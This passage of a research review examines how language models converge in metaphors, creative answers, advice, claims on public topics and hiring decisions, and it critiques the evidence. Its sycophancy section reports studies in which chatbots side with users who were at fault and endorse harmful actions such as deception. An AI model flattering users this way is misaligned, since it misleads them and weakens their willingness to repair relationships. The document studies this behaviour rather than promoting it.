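Pairs of answers with different ideas thus often score above 0.8, but this doesn't account for all the repetition. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

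The remaining excess is for repeated answers from a single model. For different models, the reported averages range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the level of pairs with different ideas. Some pairs of models are clearly above that level, but the lowest averages are weak evidence that the models share ideas. The labelled metaphors are better evidence of convergence because the labels identify the idea directly, without embeddings.

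The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is between what we would see if the models' answers were completely separate and if they were completely mixed, and nobody knows what the number would be for a group of 25 people.

People might also choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so models may reproduce a common human preference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

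### Models compared with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. For the main comparison between models and people, they kept only seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity among models.

One test asks for creative uses of a common object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 associations. A third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table shows the average distance between the responses of two people or two models, defined as 1 minus the similarity of the responses' embeddings.

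| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of associations | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The differences are large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. On a standard measure of originality, the models scored slightly higher than people on two of the tests and slightly lower on the other, so they were not simply less creative.

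Differences in length and phrasing explain some of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, the distance rose to 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, which halved the gap. The gap was smallest on the test with ten unrelated words, which is also the cleanest comparison because everyone has to give the same number of single words.

Online participants might have used chatbots, which would make people look less varied than they are. Wenger and Kenett therefore compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common. The earlier participants were more varied on one test and less varied on the other two, so chatbot use probably did not distort the results much.

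Choosing models from different companies added very little variety. On the uses test, five of Meta's Llama models had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven models from different companies. The difference was not statistically significant.

These results partly supply the human comparison missing from the work on open-ended queries. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and lists of words are very different from the advice people usually seek. According to *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the published version of the study, all the models had been through safety and conversational training. The comparison therefore can't show whether base models would have been more varied.

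Newer models remain fairly similar on open-ended queries. In the answers that Tieman and Markou collected, the average embedding similarity between two models ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. They used a different encoder from Jiang and colleagues, so these figures can't show whether models have converged further since 2025. Qiu and colleagues' comparison over time suggests that different models have become less similar to each other.

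### Possible causes of convergence

The main candidate causes are shared web text, imitation of other models' answers, and raters with similar tastes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds similar architectures and training objectives to the list.

Wenger originally suspected that models give similar answers because they share web text. She told Dolan that models are "all trained on roughly the same data" because of large collections of internet text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this idea on base models from three developers in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They began each prompt with a cheerful phrase typical of chatbots and had the models complete metaphors on five topics. The table shows each model's most common comparison and how often it appeared.

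| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The three models most often used the same metaphor for doubt and for language, and related metaphors for hope. They had not yet gone through post-training, so some of the convergence must arise before that stage. Human writing is the obvious source, but chatbot answers may also contribute. Recent web text contains many of them, and a base model trained on it could learn a chatbot's most common metaphors.

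Favorite answers inherited from base models don't fully explain why assistants agree. Two of the three base models usually compared time to a thief, whereas about 90% of the answers from the 43 assistants in the original "Hivemind" data mentioned a river. The prompts and models differ, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that later training or the wording of the prompt can change which answer a model favors.

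Fortier and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics. This was enough to bring out a clear favorite metaphor for four of the five. Adding a single example of a topic's favorite raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. A single example of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect.

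They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their own data weaken the claim that it can't introduce one, because five to seven copies of an odd metaphor about time were enough for a model to learn it. Commercial training sets are far larger, and if many of their sample answers come from the same few models, the same idea could easily appear that often.

Preference tuning at one company can also affect another company's models through imitation. Fortier and colleagues found that answers in the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages added little. This doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause, because some of Olmo 3's sample answers came from GPT-4 and other models that had already been preference-tuned. A model trained on such answers could learn to reproduce raters' tastes before its own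 preference tuning began.

The evidence on raters is less direct. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended queries, and compared their average ratings with the scores from six reward models. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Reward models therefore tend to make distinctions that people don't. Training on those distinctions would narrow a model's answers, but it would make different companies' models answer more alike only if their reward models favored the same answers. The small experiment by Hossain and colleagues also showed that this kind of training need not make models' mistakes more alike.

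### Experiments that could separate the causes

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributes to their agreement. Researchers could instead build a set of assistants in which some pairs share only one ingredient. They would train two base models on separate collections of text, fine-tune copies of each on sample answers from each of two teachers, and then tune copies of the results with each of two groups of raters, producing eight assistants. If pairs that share only a teacher agreed much more often than pairs that share only a base model or only raters, imitation of the teacher would be the main cause of agreement.

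Training base models from scratch is expensive, but researchers could start from existing base models and vary only the later stages. Olmo 3 allows an even cheaper test of imitation, because the two models that its Think line imitated are known. If imitation causes convergence, supervised fine-tuning should have moved Think's answers toward those two models' answers more than toward those of equally capable models it did not imitate.

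Researchers could test whether models' shared answers come from human writing or chatbot text by training one base model on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another on an equal amount of later text. If only the second model's most common answers matched those of today's assistants, chatbot text would be the likely source.

The most useful addition to research on shared mistakes would be to give the questions that most models get wrong to people with relevant expertise who work without chatbots. If those people chose the same wrong options, the questions would be misleading in general. If they answered correctly or made different mistakes, the shared error would be specific to the models.

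## Tests of advice: business strategy, personal problems and public questions

Multiple-choice tests and metaphors about time are very different from the advice people usually want. Advice is also harder to judge, because the best answer may depend on who is asking.

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. The models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked for a life-changing book, and chose computer science in 90% of answers about what to study. Of the answers that named a place to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer mostly led them to the same second choice.

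These questions included no details about the person asking, so general answers are unsurprising. Collier found that specific details about the user's situation changed the answers. Whether uniform advice is a problem also depends on what happens when many people follow it. An index fund remains a reasonable choice if a million other people buy one, but a degree may lose value if too many graduates compete for the same jobs.

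### Business strategy

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested whether models adapt their advice to a company's circumstances. They asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two options in seven common business trade-offs:

- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
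- centralizing or decentralizing
- short-term or long-term goals
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- standing out from competitors (differentiation) or selling a standard product at a low price (commodification)
- automating jobs or using technology to support workers (augmentation)

Published figures for the size of the study differ. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, gives 15,000 simulations. Levina's own summary gives only "thousands", which is consistent with 15,000, but the "tens of thousands" in IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* fits poorly. If 15,000 is right and the simulations were evenly divided, each model answered each trade-off about 300 times.

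The models consistently favored the same option on most of the trade-offs. According to a summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, almost all of them recommended differentiation, and they favored long-term goals and nearly always preferred augmentation to automation. The only noticeable difference was that ChatGPT tended to favor exploration, while other models leaned toward exploiting existing strengths.

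Romasanta and colleagues varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and the form of the question, such as asking for pros and cons first. Neither made much difference to the models' preferences, and detailed company descriptions reduced them only modestly.

The dilemmas had no established correct answer, so the study measured the models' preferences rather than their mistakes. But a model that always gives the same advice must be wrong for some companies if companies need different things. If 70 of 100 companies would do best by differentiating and 30 by competing on price, a model that always recommends differentiation gives those 30 the wrong advice, and consulting a second model won't help if it recommends the same thing. To show that this happens, researchers would need cases in which experts agree on the answer or the outcome is known. The closest thing to an error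 in the published summaries is that models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might be critical for a company's survival.

Uniform advice can also be worse for a group of competitors than for any one of them. If every company in a market avoids competing on price, customers who want a cheap, basic product can't find one, and a company that ignores the advice could do well. But "differentiate" is such broad advice that ten companies could follow it and end up with ten different products.

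Forcing the models to choose one option may make them look more decisive than they are in ordinary use. Without that constraint, they often recommended both options at once. Such advice is still uniform, and the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary describes these mixed strategies as risky, but the advice would not have steered a manager toward one side.

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the preferences to training text, in which words like "augmentation" have better associations than words like "commodification". Preference tuning could produce the same pattern if raters like fashionable terms. Separating the two explanations would require testing base models. Human consultants follow fashions too, so showing that models make strategy more uniform would also require comparing the models' advice with consultants' advice on the same cases.

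### Personal problems

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 situations, across 14 contexts, that people had described on Reddit. The Reddit communities had chosen the human replies, and the model replies came from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model scored each reply on how comforting or challenging it was, and on how well it supported a realistic view of the situation and the person's own choice. The two scores define five stances, which the paper calls personas.

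| Stance | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Healer | Comforts the person and supports a realistic decision |
| Stoic | Challenges the person and supports a realistic decision |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical guidance |
| Enabler | Comforts the person but accepts unsupported claims or bypasses their own judgment |
| Doomer | Challenges the person harshly and offers no way forward |

People's replies were Healer 46.2% of the time, and the rest varied with the context. The models' replies were Healer between 91.3% and 99.8% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also computed an effective number of stances,

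exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of replies that take stance i. This number is 1 if every reply takes the same stance and 5 if all five stances are equally common. It was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. With other judge models the gap changed in size, but people's replies were still more varied.

The result shows that someone who consults all three models is likely to get the same kind of reply from each, while someone who asks several people may not. It doesn't show that models are less flexible than a typical friend, because an individual person might also comfort nearly everyone. The human replies came from many authors, but each set of model replies came from a single model.

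Kumar and colleagues traced the same tendency through the training of Olmo 3. The share of Healer replies was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after preference tuning and 74.0% after the final reinforcement learning. Preference tuning added to the shift toward reassurance, but most of the shift happened during supervised fine-tuning.

### Restoring varied stances without losing quality

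Training Olmo 3 to imitate the human replies made its advice more varied but worse. In three versions of this experiment, the effective number of stances rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, which is about the human level. But when the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57–68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. Kumar and colleagues asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank the replies without knowing their source. Each imitation model ranked above the original Olmo 3 in only about a quarter of comparisons, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term.

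The most successful of the 13 training methods compared taught the model to express people's stances in its own words. For each situation, the original model wrote six replies, three of them guided by a rationale reconstructed from the human reply. A judge model picked the reply whose stance was closest to the human one, and the original model learned to imitate the selected replies. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the quality of the advice, including its truthfulness and tone, without reference to the human replies.

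The resulting model challenged the user in 51.0% of situations where a judge considered this warranted, and in 6.4% of those where the judge did not. The imitation models challenged users about as often when it was warranted, but roughly twice as often when it wasn't. Even so, the resulting model's stance matched the constructive version of the human stance in only 40.7% of cases.

A second group of 159 raters preferred the repaired model to the original 56.3% of the time when judging which would help more in the longer term, but only 49.5% of the time when judging what the person would want now. Preference data usually record immediate reactions, so ordinary preference tuning would do little to favor the repaired model's replies. The raters also rated the repaired model's advice 0.21 points more harmful on a seven-point scale, although the judge models had predicted less harm. Nobody followed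 up with the people who had asked for help, so it is unknown whether either model's advice would have worked.

The original model had the information it needed to choose a stance. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state before it replied picked the suitable stance from three constructive ones with 65.4% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for the replies themselves. A classifier that used only the model's initial numerical representation of the words reached 59.9%, so much of that information was easy to find.

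### Sycophancy

A reassuring reply can still disagree with the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much, is a different kind of uniformity. The content of the advice changes with each user's view, but the chatbot still sides with the user. If two flatmates quarrel and each tells the same chatbot about it, the chatbot may assure both that they behaved reasonably. The two answers contradict each other, so the advice could look varied when measured by embedding similarity or by the number of different recommendations.

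*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 11 models. A later version appeared in *Science* in March 2026. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

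*AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the example of someone who left trash hanging on a branch in a park with no trash cans. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a can. In a popular reply, a human explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home.

The published study's main figure is that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the 2025 version reports 47% for general advice questions as the difference between the chatbots' rate and the human rate of 39%. A relative increase also can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by design.

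When given statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person at fault. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants in both experiments to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. After the live conversations, participants in the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, than those in the other group. The effects were two to three times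 as large in the imagined conflicts. The *Science* version involved about 2,400 participants. Lee told O'Brien that a more neutral tone made no difference.

Because the experiments compared two chatbots, they don't show how participants would have responded without advice. The other chatbot may account for some of the difference by making people more willing to apologize.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. If raters also prefer such replies, preference tuning will reward agreement. Even a small majority of raters can have a large effect, because tuning can amplify their preference, as described earlier. All 11 models were sycophantic to some degree, so asking a second chatbot the same question may just get the user a second endorsement. Describing the conflict from the other person's side would be a better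 check.

### The range of claims on public topics

People also use chatbots to learn about public questions, where it matters how many different facts and arguments they encounter. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. Another model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. Wright and colleagues then computed the effective number of different claims per topic, using the formula Kumar and colleagues applied to stances. For comparison, they did the same for up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic.

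| Source | Effective number of different claims |
|---|---|
| Average model, without search results | about 940 |
| Average model, with search results | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Web search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, so GPT-5 fell about 16% short of it. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly gives 18.7% as the shortfall. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum, because their sample of web pages captured a smaller part of what a search can find. The average model was much less varied than GPT-5, even with search results to draw on.

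Nevertheless, newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This trend is more hopeful than the "Artificial Hivemind" study suggested, although larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so more variety isn't always better. It also describes each model separately, so it can't show whether GPT-5 omits the same claims as its competitors. Some omissions follow a pattern, though. For topics specific to eight countries, Wright and colleagues checked whether the models' claims matched Wikipedia in English or in the local language. The English edition was significantly better represented for five of the countries, and the local-language edition for none.

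### Existing and new policies

Chatbots may also favor whatever policy is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Wynes, Shah and Milardović at the University of Waterloo. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

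The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version twice, once with the plan as new and once with it as existing, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported the plan in about 70% of cases when it already existed and 34% when it was new. So whether the plan was described as new or existing must have changed the verdict in at least 36% of the matched pairs.

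This test can reveal a bias even if no one knows the right policy, because both versions present the same trade-off. Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, since change has downsides and people make plans around current rules. But the chatbots largely shared the tendency. Differences between them accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

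As with sycophancy, a uniform stance can produce different recommendations. If two cities with opposite policies consulted the same chatbot, it might advise each to keep its current policy. This would preserve the differences between the cities but discourage both from trying something new. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) quotes Wynes suggesting that users ask a chatbot to argue for doing something new.

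People have a status quo bias too. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* covers a related study in which models favored inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did. This suggests that models may exaggerate a human tendency rather than just copy it, although favoring inaction is not quite the same as favoring existing policy, since keeping a policy can require continued effort.

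### Do users follow the advice?

Most of these studies measured what models recommend, not what users do. Cheng and colleagues did test the effect on users and found that a single conversation can change people's judgments and intentions, but they did not check whether participants later apologized.

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot's influence depends on the decision. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a chatbot presented participants with several options and described one as the current arrangement. In a task about dividing a budget, this raised the share who chose that option from 14% to 51%. In a choice between college jobs, the share rose from 53% to 70%, but there was no significant effect in a choice of investments. The chatbot only described the options, so advice that openly favors one could have a different effect.

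According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. They were also shorter, which may account for some of the difference in purchases.

How much uniform advice makes people's choices more alike depends strongly on how many of them follow it. Suppose ten options are equally popular, and a share f of people instead follow the same suggestion. Two randomly chosen people then make the same choice with probability

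f² + (1 − f²)/10.

The first term covers pairs in which both people follow the suggestion, and the second covers all other pairs, which match 10% of the time. Without the suggestion, the probability of a match is 10%. It rises to only 10.9% if 10% of people follow the suggestion, but to 42.4% if 60% do. Even if everyone receives the same advice, their choices therefore remain almost as varied until a substantial share of people act on it.

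## Hiring: records from deployed systems and experiments with language models

Hiring allows a more direct test of the theory than most uses of AI, because researchers can compare several employers' decisions about the same person. Hedden and Raghavan describe a job seeker who learned that every firm he applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. The largest study of how often such cases occur covers millions of real applications but no language models. Two smaller studies test language models on real résumés and on artificial applicant profiles.

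### Four million applications screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers by having them play online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and contain about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them large firms in finance, technology, manufacturing and professional services.

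The pymetrics systems scored how people played games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The program then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. These systems were not language models and had no preference tuning, so the study is evidence about the effects of many employers using one supplier, not about the effects of preference tuning.

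On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

Different positions usually had different programs, but 12 of the 16 games were the same for every position. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache would have had those results used in every application for most of a year. Forty-two programs served positions at more than one company, though very few people applied to two companies that shared a program.

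### Rejections compared with a baseline of independence

Some applicants will be rejected everywhere by chance alone, so Bommasani and colleagues built a null model. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to, which gives the chance of being rejected from all of them if the decisions are independent. They then averaged this chance over everyone who had sent the same number of applications.

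More people were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted, regardless of how many applications they had sent. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.02% under the same rough calculation.

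The 4% figure represents about 21 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure is much more reliable because 35,712 people applied to four positions. The comparison excludes the roughly 84% of applicants who sent only one application through pymetrics.

A larger problem is that the baseline treats applicants as interchangeable. Suppose that 12% of applicants suit few of these jobs, and that each employer rejects 90% of them and 35% of everyone else. Suppose also that the employers share nothing and make their errors independently. The overall rejection rate would then be about 42%, as in the records. About 9% of people who apply to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 4% of those who apply to ten, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues observed.

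These numbers are invented to fit, and people who send ten applications may differ from those who send four. Still, the example shows that differences between applicants could produce most or all of the excess without any shared algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* recommends checking any finding of monoculture against several null models for reasons like this.

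### A comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues defend their baseline by applying it to hiring by companies without a common vendor. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies and recorded which applicants the employers contacted. Some of these companies probably used screening algorithms, but not all from the same supplier.

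The fictitious applicants failed everywhere about as often as independence predicts. The table shows some of the results.

| Applications sent | Fictitious applicants | Failed everywhere, predicted | Failed everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The difference between the predicted and observed rates was not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening.

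But the economists had designed their résumés to be equally appealing to each employer. Real applicants include some whom almost any employer would turn down. The economists left such people out on purpose, so the companies would have had little to agree about even if they had all used the same algorithm.

The fictitious applicants are also partly a product of the reanalysis. The economists generally did not send an identical résumé to several positions, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person's if they matched on eleven characteristics, including name, race, gender and club memberships, even if other details differed. The comparison therefore shows that the baseline works when applicants are about equally strong, but not how often independent employers would all reject the same real person. To measure that, researchers would need to send the same real applicants through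 several unrelated screening systems.

### How many applications an applicant would need

Most people in the records applied to only one or two positions, so their rejections might reflect a poor choice of job. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its programs, and obtained complete results for 939 people. None of them was rejected by every program, and the person with the fewest recommendations got 52, or about 11%.

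But nobody applies to 495 jobs. If that least-favored person picked 25 of the programs at random, they would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation.

In a more realistic version, each person could apply only to positions whose programs had also assessed people with overlapping job searches. This gave the average person 145 programs to choose from instead of the 1.23 they had actually faced. The share of people who got no recommendation fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas 10 would have been enough if the programs' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

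The simulation shows that no one was unacceptable to every pymetrics program. It doesn't show whether the programs shared errors or correct judgments, since less suitable applicants would also need to apply more widely if every employer judged well.

### Racial disparities at individual positions

The records also show that an audit that pools all of a vendor's decisions can miss disparities at individual employers. US regulators may investigate a selection method if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold.

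An overall recommendation rate can hide opposite results at different positions. Suppose a hiring system recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one position, and does the reverse for another. Each group has a 50% rate overall, but at each position one group's rate is two-thirds of the other's.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately and corrected for the large number of tests, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) fell short for Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell short, and those positions received 14.7% of applications. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, that pymetrics had earlier published combined audits to show that its tools had no measurable bias.

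About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 people reported it, so they think they have underestimated the problem. Such a disparity is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish illegal discrimination.

These results are stronger evidence of bias than of monoculture. Nearly nine in ten of the tested positions showed no shortfall for Black applicants, so the vendor's programs did not all disadvantage the same group to the same degree. The experiment with fictitious applicants, which used a different method, found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions. A common vendor may still matter, because its clients can share a fault that none of them would see in combined figures.

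### What the pymetrics records leave out

The records include the system's recommendations but not the hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues don't know how recruiters used the recommendations, and some clients preferred recommendations in three or five grades to a yes or no. Recruiters probably passed over most applicants who weren't recommended, but the data can't confirm this. The data also don't show whether applicants who failed at every pymetrics client found work with employers that used other systems.

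The study covers one vendor, and screening by games may produce different patterns from screening by résumé. The records also stop in 2022, before employers began using chatbots widely. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in a later summary, *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, that developers are now building hiring tools with language models and agents. The study does not show whether those tools reject the same people more or less often than pymetrics did.

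### Language models as résumé screeners

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score how well each of 60 real résumés fitted each of 30 real job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The résumés and job descriptions came from information technology, web development, and consulting and finance. The researchers scored 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves, using the same criteria, and treated those scores as correct.

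The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, twenty models are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But the figure probably overstates how much the models' own errors coincide, because each error is the model's score minus a human's score. If the human rates a résumé too harshly, every model appears too generous. If the human's errors were as large as each model's, and all errors were independent, this effect alone would produce a correlation of 0.5.

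The market simulation mentioned earlier used these scores. When twenty firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of them. The share was somewhat higher when all firms used models from one company, or when each used one of the five companies' latest models, and far higher when all firms used the same model.

The 20% exclusion rate is best read as a measure of agreement between firms, and a low rate isn't necessarily good. All firms in each simulated market had the same job description, so if they had all judged perfectly, they would all have excluded the same 75% of applicants. The rate would probably be lower if firms had different jobs to fill, as real firms usually do.

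### Who gets the jobs in the simulated market

Kim and colleagues also simulated the hiring that follows, which brings their results closer to the theory. Each firm had one job, and the market reached a stable matching, as in Peng and Garg's model. The researchers had rated the applicants themselves, and they compared those ratings with who was hired.

Among the markets that used language models, the best applicants were least likely to find jobs when every firm used the same model. This fits the prediction that monoculture makes firms' hires worse. But the best applicants did better when firms used the latest models than when firms chose at random from all twenty, even though the latest models produced more similar rankings.

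The likely reason is that the latest models were more accurate. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 for all twenty models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.30. Variety helped when average accuracy was the same, but in this simulation it helped less than replacing inaccurate models with more accurate ones.

In the market with a single model, the researchers picked that model at random, so it was often mediocre. They did not report a separate result for a market where every firm used the most accurate model. That case is the closest to Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's, where firms adopt a shared algorithm because it is better than the alternatives.

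Applicants who found jobs got firms they liked more, on average, when all firms used the same model. They did worst when firms ranked applicants at random, and markets with several models fell in between. Peng and Garg predict this trade-off, since an applicant who gets one offer under monoculture tends to get many to choose from. However, each market had 60 applicants for 30 jobs, so the average leaves out the half who found no job.

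The result also depends on which firms applicants prefer. In the main simulation, each applicant ranked the firms at random. When Kim and colleagues had a language model rank the firms for each applicant, applicants competed more for the same jobs and usually got jobs at firms lower on their lists. Markets with several models then gave applicants little or no advantage over random rankings.

### Ten models before and after post-training

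Neither study shows whether post-training makes models reject the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different developer. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters and included Olmo 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

In each prompt, the researchers described a job and two applicants and asked the model which one to interview. They generated the jobs and applicants from statistics on real US vacancies and online career profiles in 76 occupations. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest that the person was Black or white, male or female, and aged 22–35 or 45–58. Each model made the choice 20 times for every version, with the altered applicant listed first in half of the trials, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

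Post-training made the models' decisions much more alike. After averaging out the demographic changes, the average correlation between two models' preferences rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their reactions to those changes rose by 0.092. Most of the new agreement therefore came from something other than shared demographic bias.

Better judgment probably explains part of it. Bone and colleagues used embedding similarity to measure how closely each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These matches explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices. Race, gender and age explained about 1.5% before post-training and 1.6% after.

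### The rise in systemic rejection

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the trials. By this measure, exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

If each of the ten models had tossed a fair coin for each applicant, nine or more would have rejected the same person about 1% of the time. If all ten had always agreed, about half of the altered applicants would have counted as excluded, because each had a roughly even chance of being the weaker of the two. Both observed rates lie between these extremes. As with Kim and colleagues' measure, a group of perfect judges would have a very high exclusion rate.

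The measure may also make the base models look more diverse than they are. A model that always picks the first applicant listed would choose each person in exactly half the trials, which doesn't count as a rejection. Ten such models would exclude nobody, even though their judgments would not really differ. Post-training could raise the exclusion rate partly by making models' choices depend more on the applicants themselves.

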